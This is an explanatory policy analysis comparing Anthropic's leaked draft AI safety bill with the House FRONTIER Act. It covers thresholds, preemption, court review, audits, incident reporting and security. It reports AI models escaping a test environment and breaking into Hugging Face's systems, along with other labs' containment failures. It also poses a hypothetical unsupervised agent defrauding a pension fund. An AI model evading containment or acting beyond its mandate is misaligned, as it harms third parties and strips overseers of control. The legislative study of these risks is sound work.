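# Anthropic's draft AI safety bill compared with the FRONTIER Act

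## What are the two bills, and how did the dispute begin?

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill in the US House of Representatives that would set federal safety rules for the companies building the most powerful AI models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The Anthropic draft is a proposed federal law on the same subject. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote it and gave it to a few congressional offices in confidence, and the news organisation Politico published it on 16 October 2026. No member of Congress has introduced it.

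Both bills deal with "frontier" models, meaning the largest and most capable general-purpose systems, and with harms on the scale of a mass-casualty attack. Both call for outside experts to check developers' safety work, give the Commerce Department the leading federal role, and would override some state laws. They differ in how much authority they give the government over those experts and over models that turn out to be dangerous. AI safety advocates who read the leaked text concluded that Anthropic, long known for asking for tough rules, was now asking for weaker ones than Congress was already considering. Some argued that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under current law.

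### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The House bill began as part of a much larger one, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of that act on 4 June 2026, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*. Besides rules for frontier developers, the draft covered AI literacy, research, AI-enabled fraud and AI's effect on jobs. It also proposed $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that writes voluntary AI standards. LawAI, a legal research group, says the draft followed months of negotiation. Obernolte had long looked for a Democrat willing to sign on to a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan wrote that she changed her mind after the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattack and defence.

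Lawyers call such an override preemption. Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar the states from regulating a whole subject, as it has largely done for nuclear safety. A preemption clause overrides state rules no matter how strict or lax the federal replacement is. A weak federal law with a broad clause can therefore leave the public with less protection than before, so each side in this dispute keeps raising the question of what the states would get in exchange.

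The June draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), explains that the clause did not apply to laws of general application or laws on models already in use, but could apply to three state laws on frontier developers.

Three state laws are also central to the dispute over the later bills. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill that developers face monetary penalties if they break the commitments in those frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious safety incidents to the state. Illinois's SB 315, which legislators passed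 in May 2026, is meant to increase transparency and accountability in the largest AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Obernolte and Trahan had asked for comments on their plan. One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, opposed it outright. Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced the frontier provisions as a stand-alone bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

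Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana and Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia also signed on to the FRONTIER Act. The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer. They include model cards (published summaries of a model's abilities and tests), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It also requires the very largest developers to undergo assessments by independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the Commerce Department must license.

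The new bill had a warmer reception than the June draft. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called it the most promising legislative proposal so far for governing frontier AI. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, however, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the preemption clause and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers to report violations. Subramanyam, a sponsor, described the bill as imperfect and only a first step.

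The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. On the day it was introduced, the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. In August, Subramanyam pressed for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also wanted new wording on keeping models contained, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. On 9 September, the bill-tracking service LegiScan still listed only the introduction and referral (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A week later, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

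The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* on 7 December that November's midterm elections could bring a federal AI standard, which suggests that one is more likely in the next Congress than in this one.

### Anthropic's draft and the leak

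Anthropic put its own position to Congress six days after the Great American AI Act draft appeared. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) dates the appeal to Wednesday 10 June. The appeal was based on a policy proposal that the company calls its Advanced AI Framework. Anthropic wanted binding rules rather than transparency alone, and it wanted governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments, as the title of The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* indicates. Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted existing state rules to stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the framework. Critics later held Anthropic's own draft to that standard.

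The draft turned the framework into statutory language. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote in a public thread that policymakers wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the company shared a version with a small number of offices already working on the subject. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, quotes the thread at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and says the company circulated the draft as late as September.

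Politico first reported on Friday 16 October that Anthropic was pitching its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, citing three people familiar with the effort. According to Politico's account, relayed by Reuters in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), officials could stop a company from releasing or using a model only where there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

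Stanciuc (2026) outlines other provisions of the bill in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Independent evaluators would register with the department and check the companies' models. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights.

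Politico published the leaked text, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, links to a full PDF. The PDF has no official standing, and Congress has no numbered version to check it or any later revision against. Reuters and Stanciuc provide news summaries that rely on Politico for the thresholds. Hashim and Mowshowitz oppose the draft, so their quotations from it are better evidence of what it provides than their conclusions are.

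### A discussion text beside a bill

LawAI explains that the June text is a discussion draft, meaning that nobody has introduced it and that its purpose is to prompt discussion. Only a member of Congress can turn it into a bill by introducing it. It would then receive a number, named sponsors, a fixed public text and a committee that can hold hearings, amend the bill and send it to the floor. To become law, it would need a majority in both chambers and, normally, the president's signature.

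Anthropic's draft has none of this. The company can rewrite or drop it at any time. Any influence it has comes through congressional offices, which can copy a clause into their own bills or offer it as an amendment to H.R. 9925.

The Great American AI Act was also a discussion draft in June, but members of Congress released it under their own names and invited public comment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Anthropic's draft circulated privately until someone gave it to the press.

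Cimino stressed that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because some of the company's ideas were too new to put into legislative language. Mowshowitz replied that a company circulating a bill is showing what it is asking for, and that this text would serve as a template or anchor for others. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, because negotiators seldom open with less than they hope to end up with. The draft is therefore fair evidence of what Anthropic was willing to accept in the autumn of 2026, even if it is a poor guide to what the company thinks ideal.

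### Courts, agencies and the power to stop a model

Much of the dispute is about who decides that a model is too dangerous and how closely a judge reviews that decision. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model by emergency order. Anthropic's draft would require the Secretary to ask a court for the order.

An injunction is a court order that tells someone to do something or stop doing it, and anyone who disobeys it risks punishment for contempt. The party that wants one has to make its case to a court. Early in a lawsuit, a federal judge normally considers how likely that party is to win, whether it faces harm that money could not repair, how the order would hurt the other side, and where the public interest lies. In an emergency, the judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. Workplace safety law already works this way. Mowshowitz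 notes that the government can ask a district court to restrain an imminent danger and can get a temporary order before the employer has notice of the request.

Deference is the weight a judge gives to an agency's view. A judge who decides "without deference", the phrase Hashim quotes from the Anthropic draft, answers the question independently. Federal judges have already interpreted statutes for themselves since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so the phrase matters most for facts and forecasts, such as how capable a model is or whether its safeguards will work.

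Arbitrary-and-capricious review gives the agency far more leeway. It comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The judge asks whether the agency stayed within the law, looked at the relevant evidence and gave a reasonable explanation. If it did, its decision stands, even if the judge would have chosen differently.

In a hypothetical case, Commerce's scientists believe that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer's scientists believe that its safeguards would prevent this, and both sides have respectable evidence. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the department should win because it has explained its view and that view is reasonable. Without deference, the judge has to choose between the two groups of scientists, and the department can lose even with a sensible case.

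### The criticism and Anthropic's first reply

Mowshowitz published a first critique on Saturday 17 October, the day after the leak, and by Monday Hashim had collected several more. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and argued that it probably made a court order against a frontier model harder to get than under existing law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators who need no licence would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Hashim himself thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, although he considered its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research better. Because the FRONTIER Act grew out of a text from early June, before a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems, he thought new federal proposals should by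 now be stronger.

Cimino's thread appeared within the same few days. He grouped the complaints under preemption, blocking models, harm thresholds and updating the rules. He promised that Anthropic would revise the preemption wording to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He offered further discussion of blocking and the thresholds, but no new text.

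On 20 October Mowshowitz called the answer on preemption an improvement but still unacceptable. The same day Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the company was on the defensive. On 25 October Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, objected instead to an AI company writing its own laws on any terms. On 7 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged mistakes and said that the team had gone beyond its intended task and that he had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

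## Which developers and which harms does each bill cover?

The FRONTIER Act covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Section 2 sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would take about four months to perform that many. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust an already trained model, count towards the total. The model must also be general-purpose, meaning trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so a specialised system for designing proteins would probably fall outside the act however much computing went into it.

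Every developer over the threshold is in the lowest tier, whatever its income. The two higher tiers depend on revenue and spending on AI development, totaled for a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The Commerce Department could raise these figures but not lower them.

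Developers in the lowest tier must publish transparency reports and report incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit. Very large developers must also hire a licensed IVO. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) estimates that the top tier has roughly five companies.

The institute welcomed the absence of a revenue floor in the lowest tier. The June discussion draft had used revenue alone, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without any obligations under the bill. A developer must pass both the revenue test and the new spending test to enter a higher tier, so the institute is only partly right to credit the spending test with bringing in laboratories that spend heavily and earn little. The spending test can only reduce the number of companies in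 those tiers. A laboratory that spent $20 billion in three years and earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor, even if its models were among the most capable in the world. It could still be subject to an emergency order, because section 8 applies to every frontier developer.

Anthropic's draft probably covers the same developers as the policy framework behind it, but this is unconfirmed. In that framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The leaked text may use different numbers.

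If the draft kept these thresholds, its computing threshold would be lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but its financial thresholds would not. The framework covers a company that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and spends $2 billion a year, while the FRONTIER Act does not. A start-up that passes 10^26 operations on a budget of $400 million has duties under the FRONTIER Act but none under the framework, unless its AI revenue is high. Because the framework joins its two financial tests with "or", it also covers a laboratory that spends $20 billion and earns almost nothing. It has a single tier, so it covers a developer fully or not at all. The choice of thresholds probably matters little for the few companies that build the most capable models, since they would exceed every threshold in both texts.

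### The listed dangers

The bills use the same figures for the scale of harm but list different dangers. The right-hand column below gives the conditions for blocking a model under Anthropic's draft. It is based on news summaries such as Stanciuc's, which can easily omit a qualifying phrase.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 2 | Anthropic draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | The same |
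| Property | More than $1 billion in damage or loss | More than $1 billion in damage |
| Weapons | Assistance, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon | Biological weapons |
| Cyberattack | An attack by a model without meaningful human oversight | Cyberattack |
| Other crimes | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight | None reported |
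| Control | Evading the control of the developer or a user | Escaping the developer's control |

Chemical weapons are the clearest gap. If a model helped someone make a nerve agent, the FRONTIER Act's definition could apply, but nothing on the draft's reported list would. Anthropic's framework partly explains the choice, because it limits its own list to dangers the company considered severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term with frontier AI. Anthropic gave no separate reason for leaving out chemical or nuclear weapons.

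The FRONTIER Act also covers crimes that a model commits on its own. Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to raise money, and the agent, unsupervised, defrauds a pension fund of $2 billion. The FRONTIER Act would treat this as theft by false pretense without human oversight. It would fall under the reported list in Anthropic's draft only if the agent had also hacked something or escaped its developer's control.

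Anthropic's draft may cover more cyberattacks than the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act covers help with developing or releasing a cyber weapon, and attacks that a model carries out without meaningful supervision. If a criminal directs a model step by step through a break-in using ordinary tools, the attack might fit neither description. Accounts of Anthropic's draft mention cyberattacks with no condition about human oversight.

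The framework lists a fourth danger, automated research and development that could speed up or amplify the other three. The reported conditions for blocking a model do not include it, but Hashim says the draft has a way of handling automated AI research. Most likely, the draft addresses this through duties on developers and does not let the government block a model on that ground alone. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention automated research.

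### Foreseeable, material and imminent

Both bills let the government act on the risk of harm, before anyone has died, so someone has to judge what a model is likely to do.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, but section 2 defines neither word. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could anticipate it, and material if it is big enough to affect a sensible decision. A one-in-a-billion chance that a chatbot helps to start an epidemic may be foreseeable, since people have written about it, but it is hardly material. The developer's conduct must also "materially contribute" to the harm. It need not be the only cause, so the definition can still apply when a terrorist supplied the laboratory and the motive.

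Both bills appear to make imminence a condition for blocking a model. Reports describe the blocking test in Anthropic's draft as a foreseeable and imminent risk. The FRONTIER Act's general definition uses the phrase "foreseeable and material", but the Secretary of Commerce must also find an imminent catastrophic risk before issuing an emergency order under section 8.

The FRONTIER Act defines that as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under this wording, the risk must be present or impending, but the deaths may still be some way off. If a model on public sale can guide a novice to a dangerous pathogen, the risk is arguably present from the day of release, even if nobody has tried it yet. If "imminent" were left undefined, a judge might instead want signs that an attack was close. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) gives the test in Anthropic's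 draft as a "foreseeable, imminent risk", which could be read either way unless the draft defines the term. The difference could decide a case, because the government will often know what a model can do long before it knows who means to misuse it.

### What the FRONTIER Act leaves out

The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

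The exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer could not defend a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too. The clause on weapons lacks this limit. It covers only assistance "that is not publicly available", so a developer could argue that it excludes help anyone can get from a freely downloadable model. Congress could settle this by using the same wording in both places.

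Section 2 also narrows the $1 billion test by excluding falls in the value of shares. Intangible property does count, and that should include valuable data and similar assets. If a cyberattack wiped out a company's records and halved its share price, only the loss of the records would count towards the $1 billion.

The requirement that the harm come from "a single incident" probably excludes more than any of these. If a hundred poisoners each used a model to kill one person, the deaths would not meet the definition, even though the total would be twice the threshold.

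### The objection to "50 deaths"

Some news coverage presented the casualty figure as Anthropic's own idea. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) put both numbers in its headline. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics said the proposal let technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts".

This objection has some merit, but it applies equally to the FRONTIER Act. A model likely to kill 30 people in one attack and do less than $1 billion in damage would fall below the threshold in both bills. The figures are also normal for American legislation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that US bills on catastrophic AI risk set thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union's approach is broader and includes infrastructure disruption,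 rights violations and environmental harm. Hashim's main objections to Anthropic's draft concern evaluators, blocking and preemption, not the casualty figure.

Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken the threshold directly from California law. The framework supports this, since it recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. Its definition opens in almost the same words as the FRONTIER Act's, so both federal texts probably derive from California law. Cimino added that the threshold did not free companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools. He also conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" to make the national standard as strong as possible.

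The harm threshold comes from California's SB 53, where it is easier to justify. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and follow safety plans, and it uses the threshold to define which dangers they must plan for. A high threshold does limited damage there, because precautions against a very large attack will often prevent smaller ones. Anthropic's draft and section 8 of the FRONTIER Act use the same threshold to determine when the government may stop a model, so the government cannot use that power against any danger below it.

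Mowshowitz replied to Cimino that the thresholds had always been a compromise between people worried about AI, who want them lower, and the industry, which wants them higher. Complaints that they were too high were just as valid in earlier debates, Mowshowitz wrote, but opponents of regulation could then answer with nightmare scenarios about what a lower threshold might catch. Mowshowitz argues that the balance of power has changed and that there are now concrete examples, such as the Hugging Face incident. This argument is largely about what Congress could be persuaded to pass, and it counts against the FRONTIER Act's figures as much as Anthropic's. When the House bill appeared in July, the Canary Institute guessed that its sponsors had set the thresholds about as low as they thought they could get away with.

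### Would the Hugging Face incident count?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment during an in-house cybersecurity test and into some of Hugging Face's systems, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Hugging Face reported the intrusion, and OpenAI gave its account five days later. By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also disclosed serious containment failures (LawAI, 2026).

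This kind of conduct fits both lists, because the models escaped an environment that their developer had built to contain them and then broke into another company's systems. But LawAI and the Canary Institute describe no deaths or injuries and no damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the harm that occurred would not meet either threshold.

Both definitions concern risk, so what might have happened also matters. Hugging Face hosts models that many other organisations download, and an intruder could in principle tamper with files that end up in thousands of other systems. An official could call that a foreseeable and material risk of a billion-dollar loss. OpenAI could answer that nobody had shown how this break-in could lead to damage on that scale. Imminence would also be hard to show. If OpenAI had already contained the models when the government learned of the intrusion, officials would need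 evidence that the models could escape again.

On these facts, probably neither bill would have let the government stop the models. That supports Mowshowitz's complaint about the thresholds, because a model that escapes and attacks an outside company has shown the behaviour both bills are meant to prevent. If the government must also forecast a billion-dollar loss before it can act, it may have to wait for a worse escape.

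The FRONTIER Act would probably still have required OpenAI to report the incident, because its separate definition of a "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a frontier model, with no minimum amount of harm. The Canary Institute reads this as covering any escape from a test environment, although it wants Congress to confirm this by defining "loss of control". Anthropic's framework includes loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Its other triggers, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, would not necessarily apply to a break-in at another company, so OpenAI might not have had to report the incident under the framework. Anthropic may have widened the wording in its draft bill, since Hashim lists the handling of containment failures among the draft's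 improvements on the FRONTIER Act.

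## What must developers disclose, report and secure?

Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act contains most of its routine duties. The table shows which developers each duty would apply to and when it would start. Each tier also takes on every duty of the tiers below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

| Duty | Developers bound | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Public report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | When the bill becomes law |
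| Incident report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours | All frontier developers | When the department opens a reporting channel, at most 180 days after enactment |
| Report to law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident puts life at imminent risk | All frontier developers | When the bill becomes law |
| Summary of risks from internal use, every three months | Large and very large | When the department opens a second channel, also within 180 days |
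| Published safety framework, yearly compliance audit and registration | Large and very large | One year after enactment, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later |

*Congress moves at tech pace* calls the act "a visibility bill at heart", and section 4 fits that description because it mainly requires companies to write down what they are doing and show it to others.

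News coverage of Anthropic's draft focused on blocking and preemption and included little about routine duties. The fullest public account of the ideas behind the draft is Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, a separate policy proposal. The duties it proposes are evidence of what Anthropic supports, but the draft may word them differently or omit them.

### The safety framework and the yearly audit

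A safety framework is a developer's own account of how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does when it finds one. Under section 4(a), a large developer must publish, implement and comply with one. The framework must state the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's abilities dangerous. It must also explain how the developer tests its models against those thresholds and then decides whether to release a model or use it internally.

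The duty to comply matters most, because it makes a company's promises enforceable. Suppose a company promises in its framework that an outside team will test the safeguards on any model that could help a novice make a pathogen. If it released such a model without the test, it would violate section 4, and the US Attorney General could sue for a penalty and an injunction.

But the company writes this promise itself and can change it. After a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish a justification, so it could drop the outside test, release the model the same day and explain the change a month later. The main check on this is section 3, which requires a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. If those rules require only that a framework contain thresholds,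 companies will be able to set the thresholds wherever they like.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the act lets a company decide whether the benefits of releasing a high-risk model outweigh the dangers. He credits the act with proposing a way for the government to halt a model, but says Congress should debate seriously before leaving the first decision to firms with a strong incentive to release. The concern is fair, and it also applies to Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, which would have developers explain how they make these decisions but leaves the initial decision with them.

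The FRONTIER Act also requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety but needs no licence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to its unredacted records, systems and staff, but may forbid copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the full report.

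An audit of this kind checks only whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. Only the very large developers would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

The Advanced AI Framework has no compliance audit. The developer must instead certify each year that it has followed its safety framework, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation, and name the officer responsible. Independent evaluators must review the developer's assessment of risk, but they might not notice if the developer failed to follow its safety framework. The penalties also cover failing to publish a safety framework, carry out required evaluations or report incidents, but not failing to follow the safety framework, so a company that honestly admitted a breach in its yearly certificate might face no fine. The FRONTIER Act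 is stronger here, unless Anthropic's draft added something that the Advanced AI Framework lacks.

Anthropic's proposal has the better rule against dishonesty. It would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, evaluations and all required disclosures. Section 4(e) of the FRONTIER Act bans knowingly false statements only in the reports that accompany new models, and a separate penalty covers false registration details. A developer that misled the Commerce Department about the risks of internal use would not clearly break either of the Act's rules, though the general federal law against lying to the government could apply.

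### Reports on models and their risks

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Much of the report is basic information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. The report must also describe each catastrophic risk assessment the developer made under its safety framework and give the results.

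That last requirement may have no effect on developers in the lowest tier. A developer in that tier doesn't need a safety framework, so it may have no assessments to describe. It could probably satisfy the act with a page about the languages its model supports and the model's intended uses, even if the model was as capable as those of the largest companies. Congress could fix this by requiring every frontier developer to test for catastrophic risks before release.

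The Advanced AI Framework would require a similar document, called a system card, but for fewer releases. A developer would need one only for the general release of a model that, compared with the developer's earlier models, was materially more capable in one of the listed areas of danger or had materially weaker safeguards. A release to a few selected customers would not require a system card. The FRONTIER Act would normally require a report on such a release, although a developer can postpone publishing the report if the release is confidential for security reasons and the developer sends the report to the Commerce Department. The system card would contain more about danger than the FRONTIER Act report, including how the developer tested the model, how the model behaved and whether it changed the developer's overall estimate of risk.

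The two texts also differ on models that a company uses only in-house. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the department accepts. The Advanced AI Framework asks for a public report every six months. The report would estimate the danger that remains after safeguards, covering all the models a developer offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. It should disclose enough for a reader to follow most of the reasoning and reach much the same conclusion as someone with all the company's information.

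Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act does not give the public such an overall account, and outside scientists cannot correct mistakes in a confidential summary. However, a company could train and start using a more powerful model in the six months between public reports, and Anthropic accepts that the reports may need to become more frequent. A good law could require both the public reports and the confidential quarterly summary, since the summary would keep officials up to date between reports.

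Both texts allow companies to redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to justify each redaction and give the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. The Advanced AI Framework would let an independent evaluator read the unredacted risk report and comment publicly on whether the redactions were appropriate.

### How quickly must developers report an incident?

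Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies and state whether it involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also notify a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

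The Advanced AI Framework allows 15 days, five times the FRONTIER Act's ordinary deadline, and sets no shorter limit for emergencies. KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* described the same 15-day limit in California's SB 53 before that bill became law.

If OpenAI had first learned of the Hugging Face break-in from Hugging Face's report, and had told the government only when it gave its public account five days later, it would have missed the FRONTIER Act's deadline by two days. It would have met the Advanced AI Framework's 15-day deadline, assuming the Framework counted the incident.

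A fifteen-day reporting deadline would suit an investigation better than an emergency. When a model has escaped or a thief has its weights, officials may need to warn other companies, so a fast report is worth some inaccuracy. The best argument for a longer deadline is that developers need time to find out what happened, and a hasty report may be wrong. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by letting developers amend their reports.

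The two bills also define incidents differently. The FRONTIER Act covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, so a developer would have to report an intruder who reached them but did not copy or alter them. The Advanced AI Framework covers only theft of the weights and deliberate, malicious changes to them. However, it would share reports with other relevant federal agencies and the national laboratories, while the FRONTIER Act restricts them to people with a specific need to know. Wider sharing would help if the Commerce Department lacked the expertise to understand an incident, but each extra recipient increases the risk that sensitive details could leak.

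### Registration and penalties

A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department and pay a fee before it can lawfully develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its contacts and its main owners. For a private company, the main owners include anyone who has held at least 5 percent at any time in the past five years. The developer must renew the statement every year, or sooner if ownership of a model or other important details change.

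Registration is much less restrictive than a licence to build AI, since Section 4 gives the department no power to reject a complete and truthful statement on the grounds that it thinks a model is unsafe. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

Other violations of section 4 carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million each, and each day a violation continues counts as a new violation. A developer that filed an incident report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, and one that went a full year without a safety framework could owe up to $365 million. That would hurt most companies, but it is less than 1 percent of annual revenue for one that earns $50 billion a year.

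The Advanced AI Framework would make penalties rise with a company's global revenue and with repeated violations. This is a better design for the largest developers, because a fixed maximum deters them less as they grow. But the framework gives no percentages, so nobody can calculate whether its fines would exceed the FRONTIER Act's. A fine of 0.1 percent of revenue, for example, would often be smaller.

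State attorneys general could also enforce section 4 if they opted in to receive incident reports and risk summaries. They could sue for the same penalties and an injunction, but a lawsuit by the US Attorney General would pause a state's case over the same violations. Their role would matter most under a federal administration that did not want to enforce the act.

### Company security

Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security but does not describe them in detail. Those provisions probably drew on the Advanced AI Framework.

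It would require a security programme for a company's whole AI development environment, including the weights, the computers that train and run models, trusted partners' access, and internal development processes. The programme would have to withstand both outsiders and disloyal employees, with stronger protection where a theft would do more harm. Companies would have to regularly have specialists attack their defences, then tell the government what kinds of weakness were found and whether they had been fixed. Evaluators and others with privileged access would need suitable security of their own.

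Anthropic also wants channels for reporting distillation attacks, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and uses them to train a copy. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* names well-resourced governments among the likely attackers. A released model's safeguards do little good if a hostile state can steal the model and remove them.

The FRONTIER Act requires much less on security. A large developer's safety framework must cover cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, and the developer must follow the framework. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements could make this duty stricter. But section 4 itself does not require attack testing or a programme against insider threats, and it does not cover valuable secrets other than weights. If an engineer left with the full recipe for training a model but none of its weights, neither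 the cybersecurity clause nor the definition of a critical safety incident would cover the theft. The Advanced AI Framework expressly includes such algorithmic secrets in its attack testing. On security, Hashim's praise seems well founded.

### Containment and automated AI research

Containment means keeping a model within the systems where its developer has put it. The FRONTIER Act treats a model's evasion of control as a possible catastrophic risk, so a large developer's safety framework should address this in advance. The framework must also explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents, including loss of control. But the act does not require any particular barrier around a model or a tested way to shut it down. Its clearest rule on containment is the 72-hour report required after a failure.

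Hashim also prefers Anthropic's approach to containment failures, but does not specify whether the draft would require companies to prevent them, report them or both. The Advanced AI Framework lists loss of control as one of four dangers, so developers would have to test for it, publish the results and estimate the remaining risk, and an independent evaluator would review that estimate. But the framework does not prescribe how to contain a model.

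In June, Anthropic acknowledged that its plans for making society resilient to loss of control were less developed than those for biology and cyberattacks. It listed detecting rogue systems and building ways to contain or shut them down as promising research directions. The draft may have gone further because of the summer's containment failures, including Anthropic's own. If so, Congress would have good reason to borrow the draft's wording for the House bill.

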